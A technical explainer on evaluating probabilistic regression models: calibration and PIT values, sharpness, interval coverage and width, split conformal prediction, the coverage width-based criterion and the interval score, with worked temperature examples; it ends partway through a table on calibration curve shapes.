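# Evaluating calibration and interval coverage in regression models, and why results differ across papers

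## Predictive distributions, calibration and sharpness

Regression predicts a number from a set of inputs, such as tomorrow's noon temperature from today's weather readings, or the price of a house from its size and location. An ordinary regression model returns a single best guess, while a probabilistic one also uses probability to describe the uncertainty around that guess, for example by giving a range that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. Meteorologists, central banks and financial risk managers have used such forecasts for decades, and designers of medical and self-driving systems now want them from neural networks.

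Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated uncertainty and its actual errors. If a model's 90% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time, the model is miscalibrated, in this case overconfident. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) points out that many authors also use "calibration" for the process of repairing a model's uncertainty estimates. This second use causes some confusion, and "recalibration" is a clearer name for the repair.

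### What a model outputs

The most complete prediction a model can make is a predictive distribution, which gives the probability F(y) that the outcome will be at most y, for every value y. F is called the cumulative distribution function (CDF). Most models output a compact description of F, such as a mean and standard deviation, a set of quantiles, or an interval.

Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's noon temperature as a Gaussian distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. The τ-quantile is the value below which the distribution places a share τ of its probability. For a Gaussian, it equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is −1.645 at τ = 0.05 and +1.645 at τ = 0.95, so the quantiles are 16.71 °C and 23.29 °C. These bound the central 90% prediction interval, which is 6.58 °C wide. A central interval with nominal level 1−α runs from the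 α/2 quantile to the 1−α/2 quantile, so here α = 0.1. The 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles give a 50% interval from 18.65 °C to 21.35 °C.

Recovering a distribution from its interval requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. Dividing the width of 6.58 by 3.29 gives the standard deviation of 2 only if the distribution is Gaussian. A uniform distribution between 16.34 and 23.66 °C has the same 90% interval, but its standard deviation is 2.11. It also gives zero probability to temperatures beyond its endpoints, where the Gaussian puts about 7% of its probability.

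A set of quantiles carries more information than an interval, but it doesn't specify the distribution between the quantile levels or beyond the outermost ones. In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) compared neural networks that output a mixture of three Gaussians with networks that output 64 quantiles. They could compute the log score only for the mixtures, because it requires a probability density at the outcome.

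Current models for tabular data differ in the same way. *TabPFN-3* (2026) outputs a histogram-like distribution over bins, and users can get any quantile by inverting its CDF. *TabICLv2* (2026) outputs quantiles, which sometimes cross, so the predicted 60% quantile can be lower than the predicted 50% quantile. It puts the quantiles in increasing order and adds exponential tails at both ends to obtain a complete distribution.

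Models that give their predictive distributions in different forms must be converted to a common form before they can be compared. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) converted them to densities. For models that output bins, it divided the probability in each bin by the bin's width, interpolated between bin centres on a grid of 200 points, and rescaled the result to integrate to one. For models that output quantiles, it interpolated a CDF and differentiated it numerically. *TabReliBench* (2026) instead converted every distribution to quantiles at 199 levels, from 0.005 to 0.995. These quantiles support central intervals up to the 99% level but give no information about the tails beyond it. Any score computed after such a conversion depends on the conversion as well as the model.

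### One outcome per input

Suppose the temperature turns out to be 24 °C. The forecast probability of a higher temperature was only 2.3%, so the standard deviation of 2 °C may have been too small, or it may have been right and the day unusual. One outcome isn't enough to tell which, and the same day can't be repeated to get more.

The basic difficulty in evaluating a probabilistic model is that the true distribution of outcomes is not observed. A given input usually appears at most once in a dataset (two identical photographs are unlikely, for instance), and a single draw does not reveal the distribution it came from without strong assumptions (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020, *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*). The same paper proves that, when no single input has positive probability of recurring, no test on finite data can verify that a non-randomised model is calibrated at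 each individual input. In practice, the true distribution stays hypothetical, and the evaluator has only pairs of forecasts and outcomes (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*).

A model is average-calibrated if, over all inputs pooled together, a share τ of outcomes falls at or below the predicted τ-quantile, for every τ between 0 and 1. Each outcome is compared with the quantile predicted for its own input, which may be 17 °C on one day and 3 °C on another. *Uncertainty Toolbox* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2021) estimates the share from n test points by counting the outcomes at or below their predicted quantiles and dividing by n. If the model is average-calibrated, about 100 of 1,000 test outcomes should lie at or below their predicted 10% quantiles and about 500 at or below their predicted medians.

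If a model's quantiles are calibrated, so are its intervals. If 5% of outcomes fall below the 5% quantile and 95% fall below the 95% quantile, then 90% fall between them. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018), whose definition of calibration many machine learning papers use, states that for a calibrated model, the share of outcomes between the quantiles at any two levels τ₁ and τ₂ approaches τ₂ − τ₁ as the dataset grows.

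The probability integral transform, or PIT, is a neater way to check all levels at once. The PIT value of a test point is the predicted cumulative probability at the observed outcome, F(y). It was 0.977 on the day that reached 24 °C, and would have been 0.159 if the temperature had been 18 °C, one standard deviation below the mean. For a continuous predictive distribution, an outcome lies at or below the predicted τ-quantile exactly when its PIT value is at most τ. Average calibration therefore requires that a share τ of the PIT values be at most τ, for every τ, so that the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Statisticians usually call this property probabilistic calibration.

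A histogram makes it easy to see whether the PIT values are even, and Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. A hump in the middle means that outcomes land near the centre of their distributions too often, so the distributions are too wide. A U shape means that too many outcomes land in the tails, often because the distributions are too narrow. If the bars slope from one side to the other, the predictions are biased upwards or downwards. When the predictive distribution has jumps, as it does for counts, even a perfect forecast has uneven PIT values unless the evaluator adds a random element to the calculation.

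Average calibration is easy to check but tells users much less than they would like to know. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, place it in the bottom row of their ordering of calibration notions for regression, among the weak ones. The strongest notion, auto-calibration, requires that among all cases with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. They judge it very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes, because a flexible model rarely issues the same distribution twice.

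### Calibrated and uninformative

The weakness is clearest in a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the overall distribution of the target. For example, a model might predict the distribution of all noon temperatures at a place for every day of the year. By definition, a share τ of all temperatures lies below the τ-quantile of that distribution, so the model is perfectly average-calibrated and its 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes. But its forecast is the same for January as for July, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to wear. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast and use it as a baseline.

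Gneiting and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation. At each of 10,000 steps they drew μ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. One can think of μ as everything a forecaster could know about the state of the atmosphere. Their ideal forecaster knows μ and predicts the true distribution. The climatological forecaster always predicts the overall distribution of the outcomes, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.

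Two more forecasters know μ but distort it. The unfocused forecaster mixes the true distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. The other, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks one of three distributions at random for each forecast: the true one shifted up by half a unit, the true one shifted down by half a unit, or one centered on μ with a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

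| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width of 50% intervals | Mean width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 |

All four PIT histograms are essentially flat, and coverage, the share of outcomes inside their intervals, is nearly the same for all four forecasters. This happens because their errors cancel over many cases. For example, the climatological 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome about 98% of the time when μ is 0 and only about 80% of the time when μ is 1.5, but its average coverage over all values of μ is 90%.

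Calibration in this sense therefore does not include accuracy. Wibbeke and colleagues define the word differently, as having both accurate predictions and correct uncertainty estimates, and under their definition the climatological forecaster would hardly count as calibrated. Readers who see a model described as "well calibrated" have to find out which meaning the writer intended.

### Sharpness

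The widths in the table do separate the forecasters. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues measure it by the average width of prediction intervals, Kuleshov and colleagues by the average variance of the predictive distributions, and Dheur and Ben Taieb by the distributions' mean standard deviation. Anyone can make a model look as sharp as they like by shrinking its intervals, so a sharpness figure means little unless the reader knows whether the model is calibrated.

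Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration, a principle that much of the later literature adopted. Under this principle, the best calibrated model is the one with the most concentrated predictive distributions. In the simulation, it correctly ranks the ideal forecaster first, with a 90% interval width of 3.29, and the climatological forecaster last, with a width of 4.65.

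It does not always do so if the constraint is average calibration alone, and the same paper contains a counterexample. With one choice of numbers, outcomes scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 on half the days (noisy days) and 0.25 on the other half (quiet days). A forecaster's 90% intervals are about ±1.31 on noisy days, which is too narrow, and ±0.66 on quiet days, which is too wide. They contain 81% of outcomes on noisy days and 99% on quiet days, which averages to 90%. One can choose the predictive distributions so that the errors offset each other at every other level too, which makes the forecaster perfectly average-calibrated. Its average predicted variance is 0.39, lower than the true average of 0.53.

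The counterexample shows that a model can be sharper than the true noise and still be calibrated on average, although Chung and colleagues write that such predictions will never be calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast, and they expected this to require a much stricter form of calibration. In practice, the principle is most useful as a warning against interpreting either calibration or sharpness without the other.

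### Scores, and the trouble with comparing them

Many evaluators prefer one number that reflects calibration and sharpness together. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predictive distribution given the outcome, and the evaluator averages these penalties over the test set. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution of the outcomes, whatever that distribution is, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss a plausible but improper rule, the squared error of the predicted mean plus the predicted variance. If temperatures follow a Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, forecasting that distribution gives an expected squared error of 4 and a predicted variance of 4, for a total of 8. Forecasting the same mean with a standard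 deviation of zero gives 4 + 0 = 4. Tuning a model to this rule therefore pushes its predicted variance towards zero. The log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which later parts of the literature rely on, are proper and do not reward false certainty.

Even with sound definitions, published results are hard to compare. Chung and colleagues built Uncertainty Toolbox, an open-source Python library, in response. They noted that some papers report the likelihood of the test data, others use different proper scores, and others report calibration error. They added that "disparate implementations" of each metric often make numerical results "not directly comparable across different works, even if a similar metric is used". Four years later, Wibbeke and colleagues reported that regression metrics still differed in definition, assumptions and scale. They consider this fairly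 harmless when a researcher uses the same metric to measure one model before and after recalibration, since only the change matters. It does more harm when researchers compare methods or benchmark models across datasets, because the choice of metric alone can determine which method looks better.

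## Coverage and width of prediction intervals

Coverage, the most direct check on prediction intervals, is the share of test outcomes that fall inside them. Evaluators compare it with the nominal level 1−α, and engineering papers often call it the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). High coverage alone doesn't show that intervals are useful, because widening them can raise it. For example, an interval of −100 °C to 100 °C contains every noon temperature on Earth. Evaluators therefore also report the mean prediction interval width (MPIW), the average distance between the lower and upper bounds.

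Suppose two models predict 80% intervals for the noon temperature on the same five days.

| Day | Outcome | Model A's interval | Width | Model B's interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 °C | 16 to 22 | 6 | 17 to 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 °C | 17 to 23 (miss) | 6 | 16 to 20 (miss) | 4 |
| 3 | 15 °C | 12 to 18 | 6 | 13 to 17 | 4 |
| 4 | 21 °C | 19 to 25 | 6 | 20 to 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 17 °C | 13 to 19 | 6 | 15 to 19 | 4 |

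Each model covers four of the five outcomes, so both have a coverage of 80%, which is the nominal level. The mean width is 6 °C for model A and 4 °C for model B. Many papers divide the mean width by the range of the target, here 24 − 15 = 9 °C, which gives a normalised width (NMPIW or PINAW) of 0.67 for A and 0.44 for B. B does better on these measures because its intervals are narrower at the same coverage. However, neither coverage nor width depends on the size of a miss, and on day 2 B missed the outcome by 4 °C while A missed it by 1 °C.

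### The sampling error of coverage

Five days are far too few to measure coverage. Each test point falls either inside or outside its interval, so if the points are independent, the coverage measured on n points has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the coverage the model would reach on unlimited test data. For p = 0.8 and n = 5, that is 18 percentage points. A model with a true coverage of 80% would cover exactly four days out of five only 41% of the time.

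At a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of measured coverage is 3 percentage points with 100 test points, about 1 with 1,000 and 0.3 with 10,000. A test set of 100 is therefore too small to distinguish 88% coverage from 92%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 80% to 93% for 88 hits in 100, and from 85% to 96% for 92 hits. Two models tested on separate data need roughly 450 test points each for a gap of four percentage points to be twice its standard error. If both models are tested on the same data, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by using only the test points that one model's intervals cover and the other's miss.

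Some recent papers allow for sampling error when they evaluate coverage. In *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) accept a model's coverage if it is no more than 1.645 standard errors below the nominal level. For 90% intervals, the threshold is 85.1% on 100 test points and 88.4% on 1,000. This makes a model with correct coverage less likely to fail by chance, but it is lenient when the test set is small. A model with a true coverage of 86% would pass on 100 points more than half the time.

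The same error also distorts averages over many small test sets. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026), a time series benchmark, reports the absolute gap between coverage and 90% for each test block, and some blocks have only 10 data points. On a block that small, a perfectly calibrated method has an expected gap of about 7 percentage points, because absolute deviations above and below 90% don't cancel. A method with an average gap of 7 percentage points on such blocks may therefore be perfectly calibrated.

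The formula √(p(1−p)/n) also assumes independent test points. Errors in a time series often cluster, and one badly forecast storm can leave a week of observations outside their intervals. In such data the uncertainty about coverage is larger than the formula gives.

### Split conformal prediction

Models often miss their nominal coverage by much more than sampling error would explain. Conformal prediction methods correct this by adjusting an already trained model's intervals using held-out data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version.

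1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside m other points for calibration.
2. Compute a score for each calibration point that is larger the worse the prediction fits the outcome. The usual choice is the absolute error, |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the model's prediction.
3. Sort the m scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k, where k is (1−α)(m+1) rounded up. Call this score q.
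4. For each new input, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 calibration points and a nominal level of 90%, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 3.1 °C, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 3.1 °C. The method needs at least nine calibration points at this level. With fewer, k is larger than the number of errors, and the interval has to be infinitely wide.

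Split conformal prediction guarantees that a new outcome falls inside its interval with probability at least 1−α, however bad the model is and whatever the distribution of the data, provided the data are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that shuffling the order of the data would not change their joint distribution, as is true of independent draws from one distribution. Marques F. (2023) gives a short proof by ranks in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. If there are no ties, the new point's score is equally likely to take any of the m+1 ranks among itself and the m calibration scores, so the probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is k/(m+1). Because k is (1−α)(m+1) rounded up, this probability is at least 1−α and less than 1−α + 1/(m+1). With 99 calibration points and α = 0.1, it is exactly 90%.

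The coverage guarantee holds even for a useless model, but the intervals will be wide. The score from step 2 gives every input an interval of the same width, which suits a target whose noise is the same everywhere. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe scores that let the width vary. One divides the absolute error by the model's predicted standard deviation, so the final interval is ŷ plus or minus q standard deviations. Another measures how far the outcome lies outside two predicted quantiles, and the method then moves both quantiles outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative. All of these scores give the same guarantee, which covers all inputs together but not each particular input.

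Exchangeability fails when the data drift over time. Adaptive conformal inference is a variant for such data that adjusts its working level after every outcome, widening later intervals after a miss and narrowing them slightly after a hit. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies a version for forecasts whose outcomes arrive several steps later, and proves a bound on its coverage over a long run of forecasts. This guarantee is weaker than the one for exchangeable data, because a method can have the right average coverage over the long run and still miss often for a while after each change in the data.

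### Why conformal coverage still varies

The coverage of 90% conformal intervals varies between experiments, even on exchangeable data with an unlimited test set, because the 90% guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as test points. Once a researcher has drawn one calibration set and computed q, the true coverage of the resulting intervals is fixed, and it may be 87% or 93%. A second researcher who calibrates the same model on other data gets a different true coverage.

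This realised coverage follows a Beta distribution, a distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters k and m+1−k, whatever the model or data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as α(1−α)/(m+2) when (1−α)(m+1) is a whole number. This is nearly the formula for test error, with the size of the calibration set in place of the size of the test set. For 90% intervals, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration points and about 1 percentage point with 1,000.

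*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of true coverage across calibration samples, while the lower tail determines how often a sample gives coverage well below the target. With 100 calibration points, about one sample in 18 gives 90% intervals a true coverage below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration points are sufficient for most purposes, and *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) calculates that 96% of the distribution then lies between 88% and 92%. According to Marques F., keeping the true coverage of 90% intervals within five percentage points of 90%, with a probability of 90%, takes 90 calibration points. Keeping it within one percentage point takes 2,429, and within half a percentage point 9,733.

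A published coverage figure has error from both the finite calibration sample and the finite test sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) and Marques F. both show that the measured coverage therefore follows a Beta-binomial distribution. The true coverage follows a Beta distribution, and given that coverage, the number of test points that fall inside their intervals follows a binomial distribution. The variance of the Beta-binomial gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of measured coverage around 90% for correctly implemented 90% intervals.

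| Calibration points | 100 test points | 1,000 test points | 10,000 test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The smaller of the calibration and test samples accounts for most of the variation in measured coverage. A paper that calibrates on 100 points and tests on 10,000 can report its coverage to a tenth of a point, but repeating the experiment with a new calibration sample would typically change the result by several points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend randomly splitting the available data into calibration and test sets at least 100 times and averaging the coverage. An average clearly below the nominal level suggests a mistake in the code. This procedure checks the implementation but doesn't reduce the variation that a user with one calibration set will face.

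### When widths can be compared

Among models with the right coverage, narrower intervals are more useful, so papers often rank methods by mean width. This ranking is valid only if the widths are measured on the same data, in the same units, and at the same achieved coverage.

Achieved coverage matters most, because width rises with it. For a Gaussian distribution, the central 88% interval extends 1.555 standard deviations to each side and the central 92% interval extends 1.751, which makes it 13% wider. A model whose intervals cover 88% can therefore appear 11% sharper than an otherwise identical model whose intervals cover 92%. A test set of 100 points is too small to detect that difference in coverage, and so too small to establish whether an 11% advantage in width is real. It helps to run every model through the same conformal procedure on the same calibration points, as Schweizer and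 colleagues do for 20 combinations of predictor and score. This makes the target coverage equal, but the sampling variation remains.

Another approach is to compare widths only where a method reaches the target coverage. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), a study of methods that search for equations to fit data, averages each method's interval width over the problems on which its intervals reach that target. It says that readers must interpret this average alongside the share of problems that qualify. The share matters because each method is averaged over its own set of problems. A method that reaches the target only on easy problems, where narrow intervals suffice, will have a very narrow average width.

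Interval widths can't be meaningfully averaged over datasets with different units, such as euros and degrees. Dividing by the range of the target removes the units, but the range depends on just two outcomes. If the table had included a sixth day at 39 °C, the range would have grown from 9 to 24 °C, and a mean width of 6 °C would have normalised to 0.25 instead of 0.67. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* divides by the standard deviation of the training targets, which is less sensitive to a single extreme value. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* divides by the median calibration score, a measure of how large the forecasting errors typically are. Normalised widths from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers divide by the same quantity, computed on the same data.

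Intervals with the same nominal level can also differ in width because they are defined differently. For example, waiting times might follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so that short waits are the most common. The central 90% interval, which leaves 5% of outcomes on each side, runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours. The shortest interval that contains 90% of outcomes runs from 0 to 2.30 hours. Both have the correct coverage, but the second is over a fifth narrower. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) cites an earlier finding that comparing intervals is difficult, and perhaps unsolvable, when the evaluator specifies the coverage probability but not which quantiles the bounds should be.

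Even if all these conditions hold, the narrower intervals can be worse. The forecaster from the previous section, whose widths are wrong on both noisy and quiet days, produces 90% intervals with a mean width of 1.97, compared with 2.06 for the true intervals at the same coverage.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Reporting two numbers also leaves the evaluator to decide how much width an extra point of coverage is worth. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive Review of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals and New Advances*, compared four techniques for getting intervals from neural networks and proposed measures to assess them. One of these measures, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), combines coverage and width in one number, and lower values are better. Wibbeke and colleagues give the formula as

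CWC = NMPIW × (1 + 1{PICP < 1−α} × e^(−η(PICP − (1−α)))).

The term 1{PICP < 1−α} equals one if coverage is below the nominal level and zero otherwise. A model that reaches the nominal level therefore has a CWC equal to its normalised width. For a model that falls short, the formula multiplies the width by a factor that grows exponentially with the shortfall. The parameter η determines how fast, and Khosravi and colleagues proposed η = 50. For a 90% interval the factor is then 2.6 at a coverage of 89%, 3.7 at 88%, 13 at 85% and 149 at 80%. (Later papers use other formulas under the same name.)

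The penalty factor jumps from 1 at a coverage of exactly 90% to slightly more than 2 just below it. On a test set of 1,000 points, a model with 899 hits therefore has about twice the CWC of a model with 900 hits and the same normalised width. A model whose true coverage is exactly 90% will fall below 900 hits in nearly half of all such test sets, so chance alone can double its CWC. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a paper on wind power, contains a constructed example in which CWC ranks two sets of intervals wrongly. The sets have similar coverage, but the much narrower one has a CWC of 1.212 and the wider one 0.300.

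Khosravi and co-authors used CWC in a series of papers on electricity load, prices and wind power, both to tune their models and to compare them with others. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in their *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, raised the more basic objection that CWC is not a proper score, and that a forecaster can therefore score better than the true intervals without knowing anything more about the outcome.

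Their example is an outcome between 0 and 1 with density 12(x−½)², so values near 0 and 1 are the most likely and values near the middle almost never occur. The cumulative distribution is 4(x−½)³ + ½, and its 5% and 95% quantiles give the true central 90% interval, from 0.017 to 0.983. Its coverage is exactly 90%, so there is no penalty and the CWC equals the width, 0.966. Normalising changes nothing because the range of the outcome is 1.

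Now suppose a forecaster chooses each interval at random, reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 90% and the single point 0.5 otherwise. The full-range intervals always contain the outcome and the single points never do, so coverage is again 90%. The average width is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. These intervals contain no information about the outcome, yet their CWC of 0.9 is better than the true intervals' 0.966.

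The trick depends on the unusual density in this example. So much probability lies at the edges that going from 90% coverage to 100% adds almost no width, and the empty intervals reduce the mean width by more than that. With a Gaussian outcome of standard deviation 1, the same kind of randomisation increases the mean width. Reporting the 95% interval 94.7% of the time and a single point otherwise gives 90% coverage with a mean width of 3.71, compared with 3.29 for always reporting the 90% interval.

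Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, study nearly the same trick as a threat to the standard practice of reporting coverage and mean width together. In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Doctor Alice gives every patient an interval of 0 to 4 years. Doctor Bob gives an interval of 0 to 5 years 75% of the time, and otherwise predicts immediate recovery, an interval of zero width. Both doctors' intervals have 60% coverage, but Bob's mean width is 3.75 years and Alice's is 4.

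Min and colleagues also ran the trick on simulated data whose noise has two separate peaks. They replaced 4% of conformal intervals with single points and raised the level of the rest to compensate. At a nominal level of 80%, the mean width fell from 21.89 to 21.26, while the measured coverage was 79.2% before and 79.9% after. They prove that such gains can occur under conditions that are common when the underlying model is wrong. Researchers are unlikely to publish this trick openly, but many procedures contain randomness, for example in training a network that estimates the local noise. A researcher who retrains that network several times and reports the run with the narrowest intervals gets a similar unearned gain. Min and colleagues therefore propose also reporting how much the interval for the same input changes from run to run.

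CWC also has a simpler weakness that doesn't depend on randomisation. It multiplies the width by the penalty for low coverage, so if every interval is a single point, the width is zero and CWC takes its best possible value, zero, even if coverage is 0%.

In *Closure to the Discussion*, Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied to Pinson and Tastu and to another critical comment in the same issue. They analysed how the existing CWC had affected the quality of intervals reported in two papers, and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate intervals. Papers still disagree about using CWC. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it with η = 50 as its primary metric, and a benchmark by Wibbeke and colleagues ranks it among the most dependable measures. Schweizer and colleagues reject it because it has been strongly criticised on theoretical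 grounds and is hard to interpret. Benchmark results do not remove the mathematical objection, which matters most for tuning, where an optimiser will search for intervals that exploit the formula.

### The interval score

Pinson and Tastu noted that a simple proper alternative had existed for decades, in work that the decision theorist Robert Winkler published in 1972. The interval score, or Winkler score, of an interval from l to u with outcome y is

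(u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the interval missed the observed value, where 1 − α is the nominal coverage. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20, so a miss of one degree adds as much to the score as 20 degrees of width. The score is averaged over the test points, and lower is better.

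The factor 2/α makes the score proper. If a forecaster raises the upper bound u by a tiny amount d, the width always grows by d, but the penalty shrinks by (2/α) × d only if the outcome lies above u. The expected score falls if 2/α times the probability of an outcome above u is greater than 1, which means that the probability is greater than α/2. If the probability is smaller than α/2, lowering u reduces the expected score. The expected score is therefore lowest when exactly α/2 of the probability lies above u and, by the same argument, α/2 lies below l. These bounds are the true α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles, which form the central interval. The argument holds for a distribution of any shape with a finite mean.

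Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, reach the same result by writing the interval score as the sum of two scores for single quantiles, one per bound. They also prove it is essentially the only such score that treats misses above and below the interval alike and doesn't change when forecasts and outcomes shift by the same amount.

In Pinson and Tastu's example, the true interval has a width of 0.966. One outcome in ten falls outside it, but only by a tiny distance, because the interval almost reaches the edges of the range. The average miss distance over all outcomes is 0.0009, which adds 20 × 0.0009, or about 0.02, for an expected score of about 0.98. The random forecaster's full-range intervals score exactly 1 each. Its empty intervals have no width, but the outcome lies on average 0.375 away from 0.5, so their average score is 20 × 0.375 = 7.5. Weighting these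 scores by their frequencies gives an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.65. The true intervals now score clearly better than the random forecaster, and also better than a forecaster who always reports the full range and scores 1.

The interval score also ranks the forecaster with the wrong widths on noisy and quiet days below the true intervals. That forecaster's expected score is 2.87, against 2.58 for the true intervals, although its mean width is smaller. In the five-day table, the intervals are at the 80% level, so the penalty factor is 10. Model A's mean width of 6 and single miss by 1 °C give a score of (30 + 10)/5 = 8. Model B has narrower intervals but a worse score, (20 + 40)/5 = 12, because of a single bad miss. A few large misses can dominate the average, which is a drawback of the score, and interval scores are also noisy on small test sets.

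The interval score rewards central intervals specifically. For the exponential waiting times, the central 90% interval has an expected score of 3.97 and the shortest 90% interval has one of 4.30, so a method that correctly reports the shortest interval scores worse than one that correctly reports the central interval. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for practically relevant classes of distributions, no score has its best expected value exactly at the shortest interval. An evaluator using the interval score should therefore tell forecasters in advance to report the 5% and 95% quantiles.

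The score is in the units of the target, so averaging it over datasets has the same problem as averaging widths. *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests language models on forecasting questions with numerical answers, found that questions with very large answers would dominate the average, so it takes logarithms of the bounds and outcomes before scoring. The score remains proper for positive quantities because the 5% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 5% quantile. However, the size of a miss then depends on the ratio between the bound and the outcome rather than their difference.

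Interval scores at different nominal levels aren't comparable. For a Gaussian outcome with standard deviation 1, the lowest possible expected score is 2.54 for 50% intervals, 4.13 for 90% and 4.68 for 95%.

Schweizer and colleagues think the interval score is too mild on models whose coverage is too low. Their modified version multiplies the miss penalty by an additional factor once coverage falls below their tolerance. On a large test set, a model with 80% coverage at the 90% level receives about 2.7 times the usual penalty for its misses. That suits applications where a miss is much worse than a wide interval, but the modified score is no longer proper. A forecaster who reports the true quantiles will sometimes fall below the tolerance by chance, and can lower their expected score by making the intervals slightly wider. A cleaner way to express the same preference is to use the ordinary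 interval score at a higher nominal level, such as 95% or 99%.

Conformal methods can also return infinitely wide intervals, which have an infinite interval score. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends proper scores over coverage and width when exchangeability fails. It computes the interval score on the finite intervals only and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Readers need both figures, because a method that returns infinite intervals for all the hard inputs is scored only on the easy ones.

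## Calibration curves and calibration error

The coverage of 90% intervals tests a predictive distribution at only one nominal level. A model can have correct coverage at 90% and incorrect coverage at 50%, for example because its distributions have the wrong shape in the middle. A calibration curve shows every level in one plot, and a calibration error summarizes the plot in one number.

### From PIT values to a curve

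Kuleshov and colleagues adapted the calibration curve from a similar plot for classifiers. Plotting it requires only each test point's PIT value, which is the predicted cumulative probability at the observed outcome.

1. Compute the PIT value F(y) of every test point.
2. Choose a set of levels τ between 0 and 1.
3. At each level, count the PIT values that are at most τ and divide by n.
4. Plot this observed share on the vertical axis against τ on the horizontal axis, and draw the diagonal for comparison.

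Suppose ten days of temperature forecasts give the PIT values 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.21, 0.35, 0.48, 0.66, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.97. Two of the ten are at most 0.1, so the curve has a height of 0.2 at τ = 0.1. Its heights at τ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

The calibration curve is the cumulative distribution function of the probability integral transform (PIT) values, as in Gneiting and Resin (2021), *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. It carries the same information as a PIT histogram but needs no bins, which can be misleading. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, drew two histograms of the same 250 values. With 20 bins, every bar stayed within its 95% confidence interval, but with 50 bins some did not.

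### Reading the shape

The shapes are easiest to learn from models whose faults are known. In the table below, the outcomes and forecasts are both Gaussian, but each forecast has one fault.

| Fault in the forecast | Outcomes below the 10% quantile | Below the median | Below the 90% quantile | Coverage of central 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation half the true one | 26% | 50% | 74% | 48% |
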